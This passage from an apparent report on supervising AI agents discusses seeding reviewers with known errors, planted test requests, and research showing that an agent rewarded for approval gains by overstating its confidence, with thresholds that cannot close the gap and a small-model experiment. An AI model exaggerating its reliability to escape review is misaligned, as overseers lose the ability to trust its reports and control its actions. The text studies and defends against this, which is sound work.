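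The AWS score has a similar weakness. The share of proposed actions that operators reject limits the safety mark, so a rejection rate of 30% caps it at 70. An operator who approves everything removes the cap. In T4, where audits happen only after the agent acts, there may be no rejections to count.

Weber and Taneja recommend that the owner periodically seed the reviewer's queue with known errors, make sure that none can take effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 and normally corrects 3% of the agent's work, the agent's error rate is about 3% / 0.6, or 5%. With only 20 seeded errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which puts the agent's error rate between 3.8% and 7.8%.

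Fewer seeded errors are enough to detect a serious lapse in reviewing. If the owner investigates whenever a reviewer misses at least four of ten, a reviewer who catches half of all errors would trigger an investigation 83% of the time, and one who catches 90% would trigger one about 1% of the time. The seeded errors must resemble the agent's real ones, or the reviewer may learn to recognise them. The owner must also exclude them from the agent's record.

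AWS uses planted cases to test the agent rather than the reviewer. The system adds artificial requests with known correct behaviour to a small share of the agent's work, then checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order. This test doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but it works only for requests whose correct steps the owner can specify in advance.

AWS guidance also recommends showing reviewers similar past decisions by the same agent, which makes an unusual refund easier to notice. But a long list of earlier approvals could encourage a reviewer to approve the next one without much thought. Seeded checks with and without the list would show which effect is larger.

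### The agent's own stated confidence

A system could ask the agent how likely each action is to succeed and approve those with estimates above a threshold, instead of relying on the agent's record. The agent can give an easy email a higher estimate than a hard one, whereas a category's success rate is the same for both. But an agent that benefits from approval has a reason to exaggerate its estimates.

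Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse this conflict in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They assume that the agent knows the success probability p of its best action, that the overseer doesn't, and that p is below the approval threshold on some tasks. They prove that no agent can always choose the best action, always report p truthfully and always act without approval. This result nearly follows from the definitions, because on those tasks a truthful report is too low to win approval.

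Their result about exaggeration is more informative. Suppose the agent loses (r − p)² for reporting r instead of p, and gains b if the system approves the action. Exaggerating pays when

b > (threshold − p)²

With a threshold of 0.90 and b = 0.04, an agent gains by reporting 0.90 whenever p is between 0.70 and 0.90. The overseer can raise the threshold by √b so that the agent gains by exaggerating only when p already meets the intended standard. But for a standard of 0.90, the threshold would have to be 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, which is impossible. The remedy works only if b is at most 0.01 for a standard of 0.90 and at most 0.0001 for 0.99, so stated confidence is least dependable for the strictest standards.

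Detecting exaggeration also takes a long record. A bound in the proof guarantees false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 5% after about 150 outcomes if the agent overstates its confidence by 0.20, and after about 2,400 if it overstates it by 0.05. An owner who asks the agent for its confidence to avoid collecting outcomes would still need them to check its answers.

The theorem requires a truthful report for each action. An agent could instead report its average success rate every time and still be well calibrated by the usual tests. If that average were above the threshold, the agent could take the best action and act alone on every task. Lovén and colleagues object that such a report gives no information about the specific action. A category's success rate has the same limitation, but the agent doesn't choose it.

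The researchers tested the incentive on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and now dated model. They sampled up to 32 answers per task and selected the one that scored best on calibration plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its words. With 32 answers and the largest bonus, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome was 41% higher than without a bonus. The main results held for two other small models.

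This experiment shows what the scoring formula rewards. It doesn't show what a deployed agent learns to do, because the selector knew which answers were correct and applied the formula directly, and no model learned to exaggerate. In an abandoned version of the test, which is more relevant to stated confidence, the researchers had the model state how confident it was. It gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether or not they were correct.

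An agent that behaved this way would make Assuncao's confidence bands ineffective. Failures would raise the high limit for emails, but an agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0 would still clear any limit below 1. The owner could prevent this by using stated confidence only to send extra actions for review and not to release a category, as with the contextual predictions described earlier.

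Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to remove an agent's incentive to overstate its reliability. One is an enforced rule that the agent must report truthfully and hand tasks below the threshold to a competent person, which fails if that person approves without checking. The other is a separate critic that has the same information as the agent but gains only from accurate reports. A reviewer who labels outcomes can play a similar role if they don't benefit from the agent's promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam propose judging a deployment mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, checked against how often it regresses or has to be rolled back. Reviewers who had to meet that target would also have a reason to overstate the agent's reliability.
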